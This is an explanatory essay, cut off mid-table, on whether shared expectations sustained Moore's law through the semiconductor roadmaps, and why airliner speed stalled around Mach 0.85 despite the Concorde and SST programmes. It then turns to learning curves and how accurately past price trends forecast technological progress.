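The earliest decision that anyone explicitly traced to Moore's observation was to calculate whether much smaller transistors would still work. Mead, who did the calculations with others, said in a 1992 interview quoted by Schaller that Moore "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going." By 1972 they had published a full analysis showing that the transistors would work. Mead concluded that the law is about human belief and not physics. But physics also mattered in his account, because if the calculations had shown that smaller transistors would fail, believing in the trend would have been of little use.

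Moore described the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy only later. In 1996, according to Schaller, he called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry recognized that a firm that left the curve would fall behind. A year later he told Gibbs that it had become one "in one respect", since people knew what they had to do to stay competitive and put in the effort. In 2006 he said that the industry had not analysed its pace at first, but over time it recognized a pattern, and "we deliberately tried to continue it."

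He did not say when the change happened. His remark about 1975 suggests that it had hardly begun by then, and Mollick found that by the mid-1980s people closely identified the industry's pace with Moore's law. The law therefore probably became a target between 1975 and the mid-1980s, first in memory chips. The weak reading of MacKenzie's claim is plausible for the 1980s, when a shared expectation could have kept the pace steadier. The strong reading fails for the law's first decade, because chips improved quickly without a shared target.

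Even after Moore's law had become familiar, firms did not always spend what was needed to keep up with it. In 1984 and 1985 the industry had far more factory capacity than orders, and prices collapsed. Intel had just developed a one-megabit DRAM that was among the best available, but making it in quantity would have required about $400 million in new facilities. Nobody was making money from memory, and Moore recalled that the decision not to invest was "very easy". Intel gave up DRAM, the product that had followed Moore's law most closely, and turned to microprocessors. Memory chips continued to increase in capacity because other companies, most of them Japanese, paid for the next factories.

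## The semiconductor roadmaps and the slowing of Moore's law

American chipmakers decided to plan together because they had lost the memory market to Japanese firms. In 1987 they set up SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Department of Defense. Its planners held workshops on what American factories would need by the early 1990s. Those workshops led to the industry's roadmaps, which turned Moore's law from an expectation that each firm interpreted for itself into a published timetable.

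A roadmap is a published schedule of technical targets that many organizations use to plan their research and investment. According to *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia 1997), the people who write a roadmap also identify alternative technologies that might meet the targets and agree on a common path for research.

### How a roadmap works

*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes the American process from the inside. William Spencer ran SEMATECH, and Thomas Seidel chaired a working group on the wiring between transistors.

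The committees began by assuming that Moore's law would continue. In 1994 they took it to mean four times as many components every three years, and extended that rate for another 15 years. Many experts doubted that the industry could sustain this rate. But nobody could agree on when progress would slow or by how much, so the coordinating committee kept the old rate.

They then converted this rate into chip dimensions. The smallest feature on a chip had to shrink to about 0.7 times its previous width every three years, which halves the area of each component. At that pace, feature width fell from 0.35 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in 1995 to 0.07 in 2010, while memory chips grew from 64 million bits to 64 billion.

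Specialist groups worked out what these figures required of each manufacturing step, such as lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern on the silicon. The 1992 roadmap also included a budget, in which lithography could account for $1.40, or 35 percent, of the $4.00 cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon. A company designing a lithography machine could therefore estimate what its customers could afford.

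In *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, Kyu describes how the committees put the requirements in tables with a column for each year and coloured each cell by difficulty. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew how to meet the requirement. Engineers called the red cells the "redbrick wall". Kyu suspects that the committees looked 15 years ahead because that was far enough to reach problems without known solutions.

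The colours helped people decide who should pay for what. The committees expected companies to fund work on the next two generations of chips themselves. Companies, universities and governments would share the cost of the following two, and universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead the work on the fifth. The American government used the roadmap to set research priorities, and SEMATECH organized its own programmes around it, although the roadmap did not name a preferred solution or assign money.

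Kyu follows one requirement, the area of a memory cell, through successive editions. In 2001 the committees wanted a cell of 0.0041 square micrometres by 2013, and marked it red. By 2007 researchers had found a solution, a radically different transistor structure, and by 2013 it was ready for mass production. The 2013 edition gave that year's cell as 0.0047 square micrometres, only 15 percent larger than the 2001 forecast. The editions in between were less accurate, with forecasts for 2013 ranging from 0.0031 to 0.0061, because the committees kept slowing the schedule and then speeding it up again.

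### From national to international roadmaps

In April 1991 nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government met in North Carolina to discuss whether American firms could make chips with 0.12-micrometre features by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. The industry generally thought it could, but questioned whether going faster would be profitable.

Moore, by then the chairman of Intel, took over the work as head of the Semiconductor Industry Association's technology committee. In November 1992, about 200 people attended the Texas workshop that produced the first 15-year roadmap. National editions followed in 1994 and 1997. Moore's role fits the argument in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that he and his associates used roadmaps to set the industry's direction and pace.

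In 1998 the American organizers invited the industry associations of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join them. The organizers were already giving the roadmaps away worldwide, and American chipmakers depended on foreign suppliers. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors replaced the national roadmap, with a full revision every two years.

### Why separate firms need a common date

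A new generation of chips needs new machines and materials from many companies. If supplier *i* is ready at date *t*ᵢ, production can begin only at

*T* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ),

the date when the last of them is ready. A supplier who finishes before then has spent money early and must wait for orders. If each supplier expects the others to take three years, it is sensible to take three years, and if each expects two, it is sensible to hurry. Any date that all of them can meet will confirm itself once they all expect it. But one failure is enough to delay everyone. With ten suppliers who each have a 90 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all ten are ready is only 35 percent, which is why the committees spent so much effort looking for problems that could hold up the whole schedule.

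In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody adds that chipmakers had made this problem worse by giving up their own long-range research and leaving it to equipment makers, universities and government agencies. These groups could not see all of one another's plans, but each still needed something to aim at.

Mody reports that another historian, David Brock, likens Moore's law to an act of Congress. In Brock's view, the industry's leading institutions have in effect "legislated" that the trend will continue, because it helps them coordinate. The opposite view, which Mody attributes to the writer Kevin Kelly, is that the trend is inherent in the materials and that people can do little to change its speed. Brock's comparison explains why firms would want a rule, but nobody could fine a chipmaker for missing a date, and a roadmap committee couldn't solve a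 manufacturing problem by voting. American firms did need actual legislation to meet at all. A 1984 law gave research consortia partial protection from antitrust suits, in which courts might otherwise have treated an agreement among competitors about timing as collusion.

The accounting scholars Peter Miller and Ted O'Leary studied how these shared dates entered firms' investment decisions. Their 2007 paper on the microprocessor industry calls Moore's law and the roadmaps "mediating instruments" because managers use them to align their own capital spending with that of other firms. A factory for the next generation of chips is a poor investment if the machines to fill it arrive two years late. Managers therefore need an assumption about many other companies' budgets to calculate the return on the factory, and they can take it from the roadmap.

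### Whether the roadmaps changed the pace

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, the chip industry introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years. The economist Kenneth Flamm writes in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) that SEMATECH reorganized in 1992 and set out to shorten the interval to two years. The 1994 roadmap still used three-year intervals, but chipmakers soon got ahead of it. The table gives feature sizes in nanometres (nm), or thousandths of a micrometre.

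| Generation in the 1994 roadmap | Planned year | Actual year | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 | 1 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 | 2 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 | 3 |
| 100 nm (90 nm in practice) | 2007 | 2004 | 3 |
| 70 nm (65 nm in practice) | 2010 | 2006 | 4 |

The industry had almost achieved the goal of the 1991 workshop, 0.12 micrometres by 2000, which had seemed economically doubtful at the time.

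The change came soon after the roadmaps began, as we would expect if coordination sped up the work. But firms beat every published date, so the dates were not self-fulfilling. The committees adopted the two-year interval in 1997, after chipmakers had achieved it once. In 1999 the committees proposed going back to a longer interval, and chipmakers ignored them. Firms seem to have acted on what they expected their rivals to do, even when the published schedule differed.

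*Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) describes two ways SEMATECH could have had an effect. Its members may have solved technical problems sooner by working together, or they may have just announced new targets, which suppliers believed and then worked to meet. Only the second is a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Flamm thinks it may be impossible to tell how much each contributed.

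South Korean and Taiwanese firms were also becoming strong competitors, which gave everyone a reason to hurry. Intel was also catching up. After it gave up memory chips in 1985, its factories fell behind the memory makers' and were three years behind in 1991. Flamm (2021) reports in *Measuring Moore's Law* that Intel then moved to a new generation every two years while the rest of the industry took three, and caught up in 1997. Catching up is easier than leading, because a firm that is behind can buy machines that others have already tried. But Intel kept to two years after that, when it needed machines that didn't yet exist and a shared schedule would have helped most.

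Flamm also estimated how much the faster pace mattered to prices. If each generation halves the area of a transistor and processing a given area of silicon always costs the same, the cost of a transistor after *t* years is

*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the number of years between generations. The cost falls by 21 percent a year if *T* is three and by 29 percent if it is two. Actual prices fell much faster than that. Adjusted for quality, the price of microprocessors dropped by 40 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62 percent a year from 1995 to 1999.

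Flamm estimates that cheaper manufacturing accounts for about half of the fall in microprocessor prices, and that the shorter interval accounts for between a sixth and a third of that half, or 8 to 17 percent of the whole fall. Flamm notes that this leaves out some gains in quality that came with smaller transistors. Prices also began to fall faster for diodes and other simple components that don't need the finest lines, so competition and demand must have contributed a lot to the faster decline.

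Flamm had some reason to favor SEMATECH, since as a government official he helped devise the policy of opening it to foreign firms, and he later worked for it as a consultant. But he himself reports most of the evidence for other explanations. The roadmaps probably helped the industry move from a three-year to a two-year interval and stay there, which supports the weak reading of MacKenzie's claim.

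### More researchers for each doubling

The steady growth in the number of components per chip concealed a large increase in the work behind it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They treat growth as the product of two terms,

*g* = *α* × *S*,

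where *g* is the growth rate, *S* the number of researchers and *α* their productivity. If *g* stays the same while *S* rises 18-fold, *α* must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier value. If chipmakers cut their research staff back to the numbers of the early 1970s, the next doubling would take about 36 years instead of two.

This is good evidence that people sustained Moore's law, because the curve stayed straight only while the industry kept hiring, but it is much weaker evidence that they did so because of a forecast. Spencer and Seidel put the industry's growth at over 15 percent a year for several decades, while an 18-fold increase in researchers over about 45 years is less than 7 percent a year. Rising sales could have paid for most or all of the extra researchers, and a firm that expected to profit from better chips would have hired them without a roadmap.

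*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the estimate to automated research. It points out that increasing the number of human researchers 18-fold took decades, whereas a company might increase the number of copies of an artificial researcher about 20-fold within hours or weeks. That could more than make up for the rising difficulty of research. In chipmaking, however, researchers also need test wafers, new machines and factories, which take much longer to produce than copies of a program.

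### The clock speeds that heat prevented

The roadmaps contained forecasts of processor speed as well as density. A processor's clock sets how many steps it performs each second, and until the early 2000s clock speeds rose with every generation. The physics behind this came from Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, who published it in 1974. A switching transistor uses power

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*,

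where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the clock frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor *k*, usually about 1.4. Capacitance and voltage both fall by *k*, and the transistor can switch *k* times as fast, so its power falls by *k*². The same area now holds *k*² times as many transistors, and the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. Chipmakers got a faster processor that was no harder to cool.

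The voltage had to keep falling for this to work. But at low voltages, transistors leak current even when switched off. If engineers hold the voltage constant while shrinking the transistor and speeding up the clock, *P* does not change, and *k*² times as many transistors in the same area produce twice as much heat. Around 2003 and 2004, processors became too hot to cool affordably, and clock speeds stopped rising.

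The committees were slow to lower their forecasts for clock frequency. Up to 2000 they assumed that it would double with each generation. From 2001 they explained why that could not continue, but they still expected substantial growth, which was about 17 percent a year until 2022 in the 2005 edition. In 2007, at least three years after clock speeds had stalled, they reduced the rate to about 8 percent because of limits on power, and they later cut it to about 4 percent.

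Even the 2007 forecast was far too high. It began at 4.7 gigahertz (billions of cycles per second) in 2007, and growth of 8 percent a year would have taken it to about 9.4 by 2016. At 17 percent a year, it would have reached almost 20. Intel's fastest processors ran at about 4 gigahertz, and IBM reached 5.5 in 2012 only in a mainframe with advanced cooling.

The committees had warned that their figures were targets, and that nobody knew how to meet some of them. The misses therefore count less against the figures as predictions, but the figures are more useful as evidence about self-fulfilling prophecies. The committees published density and clock-speed targets in the same documents, for the same companies. The industry more or less kept meeting the density targets for another decade, but it never came close to the clock-speed targets. Engineers still had ways to make transistors smaller,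 but they had no affordable way to remove the extra heat that higher clock speeds produced.

Chipmakers used the additional transistors to put several processors on each chip. This helped only programs that could divide their work among the processors, and many could not. Flamm found that the performance of Intel's desktop processors on a standard set of non-mathematical tests rose by 58 percent a year in the late 1990s, but only 17 percent a year between 2005 and 2016.

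### Intel's delays and the end of the shared roadmap

By 2007 Intel was presenting the two-year interval to customers as "tick-tock", with smaller transistors one year and a new processor design the next. It kept to the interval until its 14-nanometre generation, introduced in 2014. Intel acknowledged in its annual report for 2016 that tick-tock was over. The 10-nanometre generation had been due that year, but Intel did not sell it in quantity until 2019.

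Intel had publicly committed to the schedule, its managers had planned by it for two decades, and it was losing its lead to competitors. It still missed its date, so a strong expectation and a strong motive are not enough to keep a trend going.

Cost had become a problem earlier. The industry had kept each square millimetre of silicon affordable to process partly by moving to larger wafers. In 2005 Intel expected to adopt 450-millimetre wafers with its 22-nanometre generation. That generation arrived in 2012, but Intel never moved to the larger wafers. By Intel's figures, each square millimetre of silicon cost two and a half times as much to process at 14 nanometres as at 130.

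Intel still reported that its cost per transistor had fallen by about 89 percent between those two generations. Flamm is wary of Intel's figures because they show the area per transistor shrinking by exactly the same percentage in five successive generations. He suspects that Intel calculated the area from the long-run trend instead of measuring its products. But several firms that paid other companies to make their chips complained from about 2012 that transistors were no longer getting cheaper, and the graphics-chip designers Nvidia and AMD skipped a generation and waited five years for the next one. In 2015 a Samsung manager said that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres.

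The international roadmap ended during these years. Flamm dates its last official edition, which was incomplete, to 2012 and says that Intel and others reportedly withdrew around then. Kyu puts the end in 2015 and quotes figures from a 2013 edition, so the later date is more likely. By then a factory cost about $14 billion, and only a few companies could still afford to stay at the leading edge. They needed a public timetable less because each could deal directly with its main suppliers.

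It is more likely that the same difficulties ended both the two-year interval and the agreement to plan by it than that the loss of the roadmap caused the slowdown. The committees had been discussing the end of Moore's law since 2003, and costs were already a problem when firms began to leave.

A successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, published its first report in 2017 and was still appearing in 2023, when Gargini wrote its chairman's editorial, *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023). The obstacles were closer in the first report, where the red cells for memory-cell area were four years away, compared with twelve in 2001.

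### Chip scaling in 2025 and 2026

Chips are still improving, but more slowly. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), now the leading manufacturer, began volume production of its 3-nanometre generation at the end of 2022 and of its 2-nanometre generation at the end of 2025. Generations were also three years apart in the decades before the roadmaps, but each one now brings a smaller gain. Names such as "2-nanometre" no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip.

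By TSMC's own figures, the density of a typical chip rose about 30 percent from 5 nanometres to 3 nanometres, and about 15 percent more at 2 nanometres. Density therefore grew about 50 percent in the five years after 5-nanometre production began in 2020. Doubling every two years would have multiplied it by more than five. The figures are for a mixture of circuits, and the logic circuits that do the calculating have shrunk faster than the memory.

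Such small gains also make it harder to reduce costs. When a new generation doubled density, each transistor became cheaper as long as the cost of processing a wafer less than doubled. When density rises by only 15 percent, a 15 percent increase in wafer cost cancels the saving. Customers may still pay for the new generation because it uses less power, but Moore's 1965 argument was based on components becoming cheaper.

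*Below the Surface* (2026) treats Moore's law as a case in which physical limits and rising costs act together and are hard to separate. Engineers can still make smaller transistors, but each reduction takes more researchers and more expensive factories, and at some point customers would rather buy more chips than denser ones.

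## Airliner speed: an expected trend that stopped

Growth in chip density slowed gradually after half a century, but airliners stopped getting much faster around 1960. At the time, most of the people who built and bought airliners expected them to fly at twice the speed of sound within about fifteen years. MacKenzie cites this failed prediction to show that shared belief can't sustain every trend. The failure needs explaining because four governments and many of the world's large airlines acted on the belief.

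### Thirty years of faster airliners

In 1933 the Boeing 247 carried ten passengers at 180 miles (290 kilometres) per hour (Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley, 1978, *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*). According to *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a 1999 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, propeller airliner speeds rose from about 100 to 300 knots in twenty years. The first successful jets cruised at about 450 knots and later ones at about 500.

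| Airliner | Date | Cruising speed |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 247 | 1933 | 290 km/h |
| Last large propeller airliners | 1950s | 550 km/h |
| First successful jets | late 1950s | 830 km/h |
| Concorde | 1976 | 2,170 km/h |
| Typical jets | late 1990s | 930 km/h |
| Boeing 787 | 2012 | 900 km/h |

Tripling in twenty years is growth of about 5.6 percent a year. At that rate, airliners would have gone from the speed of the first jets to the speed of Concorde in about 17 years, and Concorde entered service almost exactly on that schedule. The people who planned it in the early 1960s were extending a real trend at its usual pace. If the same rate had continued to 2026, airliners would fly faster than a satellite in low orbit. The trend therefore had to end somewhere, but no one could have predicted where from past speeds alone.

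Until the 1960s, speed had also paid for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues measure an airliner's productivity as its speed multiplied by its number of seats. An aircraft that flies twice as fast can make nearly twice as many trips with the same crew, so a faster airliner could also be cheaper to run. They found that airlines adopted new technology only when it lowered costs or brought some benefit besides speed. Airlines also got much of the research at little cost, because government laboratories worked on streamlining and the US Navy supported the development of better engines.

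### Who planned by the trend

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde together. In June 1963 Pan American, the leading American international airline, took options on six. Within days President John F. Kennedy announced an American supersonic programme, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would run. The Soviet Union was developing the Tupolev Tu-144, which first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde.

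Boeing won the American competition with a design for Mach 2.7, or 2.7 times the speed of sound. Concorde could not go much above Mach 2 because friction with the air would have overheated its aluminium structure, so Boeing planned to use titanium. As with Neil Lincoln's supercomputer, the planners set a speed that would beat their competitors and left the engineers to work out how to reach it.

By the late 1960s, 16 airlines held options on 74 Concordes, and 26 airlines had reserved 122 of the Boeing aircraft. The airlines believed in supersonic travel less strongly than these numbers suggest. An option cost far less than an aircraft, so even an airline that doubted the idea had reason to buy one in case its rivals were right.

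Boeing's 747 is better evidence, because the expectation influenced its design. Boeing and Pan American expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance passenger travel soon and 747s to end up carrying freight. So the designers put the cockpit above the main deck, which let the nose open for loading, and made the body wide enough for two rows of freight containers. The wide body also held many passengers, which made seats cheap and Concorde harder to sell. The forecast was at most partly responsible for this, since Pan American wanted a very large aircraft anyway.

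A treaty with France, as well as the belief that airliners would get faster, kept Concorde going. A new British government wanted to cancel the aircraft in 1964 but found that the treaty had no provision for leaving, so Britain kept paying for an aircraft that many of its ministers no longer wanted.

### Drag and fuel

Propellers lose thrust at about two-thirds to three-quarters of the speed of sound. Jet engines removed that limit, but drag then became the next one. As an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, air passing over the wings becomes supersonic in places and forms shock waves, which sharply increase drag. Sweeping the wings back delays this increase to higher speeds. Rosenberg and colleagues note that jet engines and swept wings happened to become available at about the same time. Together they allowed airliners to reach about 85 percent of the speed of sound, but an airliner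 flying faster than sound can't avoid the shock waves.

The effect on fuel is easy to estimate. In level flight, lift equals the aircraft's weight *W*, so the drag is *W* divided by the ratio of lift to drag, *L*/*D*. If the engines turn a share *η* of the fuel's energy into useful work, the energy needed for each metre of flight is

*E* = *W* / (*η* × *L*/*D*).

A large jet of 1970 had a lift-to-drag ratio of about 17 and an *η* of about one-third. At Mach 2, Concorde's engines were more efficient, with an *η* of about 0.4, but its lift-to-drag ratio was only about 7. It therefore needed twice as much fuel to move each tonne a given distance. It also weighed more per seat than a 747, so it burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger.

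Concorde's speed did not make up for its small cabin. With 100 seats, it produced about 217,000 seat-kilometres per hour, while a 747 with 370 seats produced about 333,000 at less than half the speed.

### The sonic boom

The shock waves from a supersonic aircraft merge into two sudden changes of pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people on the ground hear as a boom. The boom follows the aircraft along the whole supersonic part of the route, rather than occurring only when the aircraft passes the speed of sound.

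In 1964 the American government flew supersonic military aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months, usually making eight sonic booms a day. About a quarter of the residents surveyed at the end said they could not learn to live with that many. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) traces the ban on civil supersonic flight over American land to the strong public reaction to tests of this kind. When the FAA adopted the ban in 1973, researchers could not identify a level of boom that the public would accept, so the agency prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 without special permission.

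The ban ruled out supersonic Concorde flights between New York and California, and on most routes into the American interior. Other countries adopted similar rules. This left mainly ocean crossings, and Concorde could not cross the Pacific without refuelling.

### The vote of 1971

By then Congress had ended the American programme. In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to remove its funding, but negotiators from the two houses restored it. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023), the Senate then blocked the whole transport budget, and Congress had to pass a temporary law that funded the programme until the end of March.

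Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > House > Vote 14* records that the House voted 217 to 204 on 18 March 1971 to stop funding the supersonic transport (SST). Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring $134 million for two prototypes. President Richard Nixon supported the money, and *Senate Defeats SST*, a news report from the time, also mentions pressure from trade unions and industry. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. The League of Conservation Voters' *SST* counts a "no" as the environmental vote. Supporters tried again in May, but the Senate voted 58 to 37 to remove $85.3 million from another bill, according to Voteview.

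The March votes were close enough that a switch by three senators or seven representatives would have reversed the result in that chamber. MacKenzie and others who study social shaping look for this kind of contingency, and it could suggest that Congress was to blame for the end of the trend.

### Physics, cost and politics

The European and Soviet programmes show what might have happened if Congress had voted the other way. Britain and France kept funding Concorde, but only their state-owned national airlines put it into service, with 14 aircraft between them. Its development cost grew from an estimated £150 million in 1962 to more than £1 billion by the mid-1970s, partly through inflation. The two governments could not recover that money from so few sales. Concorde flew passengers until 2003, and no airline has replaced it with anything as fast.

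The Soviet government had no hostile legislature and could let the Tu-144 fly supersonically over its own territory, which it did between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in what is now Kazakhstan. Passenger service began in November 1977 and ended after about seven months and 55 flights. Noise rules had little to do with the failure. The aircraft burned too much fuel and was unreliable, which also makes it a poor guide to what a better aircraft could have done.

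The order of events also limits how much the ban and the price of oil can explain. Pan American and Trans World Airlines gave up their Concorde options in January 1973, a few weeks before the FAA issued the ban and nine months before the oil crisis. However, airlines had expected a ban for years, and that expectation may have affected their decisions.

In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound, perhaps 15 percent faster than other airliners. It would have caused no sonic boom, and no rule prohibited it. But airlines preferred lower fuel bills, and at the end of 2002 Boeing dropped it and went on to develop the 787. The slump in air travel after the attacks of September 2001 also hurt the chances of an expensive new aircraft, but airlines did not ask for the Sonic Cruiser again when traffic recovered.

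Cost therefore deserves the most weight, and much of it came from physics. Politics mattered less, though the ban made a small market smaller and Congress ended the American programme early. It is hard to estimate how a larger market would have affected the cost. Rosenberg and colleagues stress that most of the economic gain from a new kind of aircraft comes after it enters service, as manufacturers make many small improvements. Concorde's makers sold too few aircraft for that to happen. With American land routes open, they might have sold enough to pay for a quieter, more fuel-efficient successor, but we can't tell from the records of a 14-aircraft fleet how good it would have been.

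### Why the same mixture worked for chips

Chipmakers also had a shared expectation, government money and foreign rivals. But for decades a smaller transistor was cheaper, faster and no harder to cool, so revenue from each generation funded the next. Once airliners came close to the speed of sound, flying faster made each seat more expensive. Governments could pay to develop a faster airliner, but they could not make airlines want to fly hundreds of them. The chip roadmaps' failed clock-speed forecasts are a closer match to airliner speed, because heat made further increases in clock speed too expensive as well.

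Chipmakers could also improve in small steps, because a chip with features 30 percent narrower was a product they could sell. An airliner 30 percent faster than a 747 would fly at about Mach 1.1, with most of the disadvantages of supersonic flight and little of the time savings. Aircraft manufacturers therefore had to attempt a jump to Mach 2 or more, with a new structure and new engines, before they could learn whether a market existed.

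A supersonic airliner's sonic boom also disturbs people under its flight path, whereas chips rarely bothered anyone who hadn't bought one.

Aircraft manufacturers kept improving their products. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* reported that the fuel efficiency of new airliners rose by about 70 percent between 1950 and 1997, and projected further gains but no significant rise in speed for fifty years. The National Academies' *Aeronautical Technologies for the Twenty-First Century* (1992) advised NASA to do more work on subsonic airliners than on the supersonic one it was then studying. Planners had come to expect constant speed and falling fuel use, and engineers worked on improvements that airlines would pay for.

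### The overland ban and new supersonic aircraft in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban. The FAA still had to write a new rule, although some coverage treated the order as the end of the ban. It published a proposal in the summer of 2026 and took comments until 17 August. Later that month the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the ban as still in force, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December.

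Congress is working on the same change. The House passed a bill in March 2026, and a Senate committee approved it in July (Office of Rep. Troy Nehls, *Rep. Troy E. Nehls Applauds U.S. Senate Committee*, 2026). The bill would allow supersonic flight over land if no boom reaches the ground. It would also require noise standards by April 2027 (AVweb, *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight*).

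The FAA's proposal would replace the speed limit with a sonic boom limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot of extra pressure on the ground. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot. The agency expects aircraft to meet the limit using a technique called Mach cutoff, which the Colorado company Boom Supersonic demonstrated with a small test aircraft in February 2025.

Mach cutoff works because sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air where airliners cruise. Shock waves heading downwards bend as they reach warmer air, and can turn back up before they reach the ground. In still air this happens if the aircraft flies more slowly than the speed of sound at ground level, which is about 340 metres per second. At cruising height the speed of sound is about 295, so the highest permissible Mach number is

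*M* = 340 / 295 ≈ 1.15.

That is about 1,220 kilometres per hour, a third faster than an ordinary airliner, and would take roughly an hour off a flight across the United States. The proposed rule would therefore not open American land routes to aircraft flying at Concorde's speed. NASA is testing an aircraft, the X-59, whose shape softens the boom to a thump, but the proposal would not allow even a soft boom above the limit. The FAA has also not yet set the take-off and landing noise limits that a new airliner would need.

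Boom Supersonic plans to build Overture, an airliner with 60 to 80 seats that would fly at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde. The company lists 130 orders and pre-orders in its *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) and says it has raised nearly $1 billion. EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) reports that Scott Kirby, the head of Boom's customer United Airlines, said in October 2026 that Overture would not be ready in 2029 as planned.

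Opinions differ about demand for supersonic travel. The head of Air France thinks it costs too much to become common. Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, replies in Skift's *New York to London in 3 Hours?* that Concorde was a prestige project that never put commercial success first. He thinks there is a market for more than 1,000 Overtures. One Mile at a Time's *Boom CEO Makes Business Case For Supersonic Travel (It's A Stretch)* argues that this estimate assumes Boom would win every business-class passenger on long enough routes over water.

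Boom is now counting on turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres to pay for the airliner. The turbines use an adapted version of its engine's core, and Aerospace America reports $1.2 billion in orders. The company first ran a prototype of the core in November 2026, according to *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026). If Overture flies, sales for ocean routes will show whether costs have fallen enough since Concorde, because the ban never applied there. Sales for land routes will be a weaker test of how much the ban mattered, since the new rule would keep those flights close to Mach 1.

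## Solar panels and other technologies that improve without a shared target

Some technologies improved steadily although nobody had set a pace for them. They are more awkward for MacKenzie's argument than airliners, which belief could not keep getting faster. The price of polystyrene fell by about 6 percent a year for 25 years, and plastics makers had nothing like the chip industry's roadmaps, so chips might have improved just as regularly without Moore's law to plan by.

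### The learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published a study of what it cost to build aircraft. The cost of each one fell by a roughly constant percentage every time the total number built doubled. This is a learning curve, also called Wright's law:

*c*(*Q*) = *c*₁ × *Q*^(−*α*),

where *Q* is the number of units made so far, *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit, and *α* determines how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*α*).

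*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.8 as a typical value for that multiplier, which makes *α* about 0.32. Cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $11. The manufacturer has to make one more unit to get the first 20 percent reduction, but 512 more to get the tenth.

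The formula has no dates in it, so it is a conditional regularity. The yearly fall in cost depends on how fast cumulative production grows. If cumulative production grows by 30 percent a year, a product on this curve gets about 8 percent cheaper each year, compared with 1.6 percent if it grows by 5 percent a year.

### Forecasting from old prices

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested whether such curves can predict anything. They collected prices and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted several formulas to the data up to a given past date, then compared each formula's forecast with what happened. Among them were Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production, and a generalized Moore's law, in which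 cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law had only a slight advantage, and that when one formula was wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction.

Devendra Sahal, an earlier researcher on technical change, had worked out why the two might be hard to separate. Suppose that a technology's cost falls at a steady rate *m* per year while its cumulative production grows at a steady rate *g*. The cost then also follows a learning curve, with

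*α* = *m*/*g*.

Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured values of *α* closely matched Sahal's formula. Their data therefore can't show whether costs fell because people made more or simply because time passed. The best test would be a technology whose production shrank, but they had hardly any examples. It is also uncertain whether higher production caused the lower costs, since a product that becomes cheaper for some other reason will sell more.

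Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, concentrated on how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper. For the other 53 they treated each year's price as the previous year's price, changed by an average percentage and a random shock. The shocks accumulate, and a forecaster who has only a few years of data will also get the average wrong. In the basic version of their model, the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead is proportional to

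*τ* + *τ*²/*m*,

where *m* is now the number of past yearly changes used to make the forecast. With *m* equal to five, a forecast for ten years ahead has a typical error five times as large as a forecast for next year. They made more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, and the errors grew about as the formula predicted, once they allowed for good and bad years tending to come in runs.

| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in price per year |
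|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 44% |
| DRAM memory chips | 37 | 36% |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% |
| Polystyrene | 26 | 6% |
| Beer (Japan) | 18 | 3% |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% |

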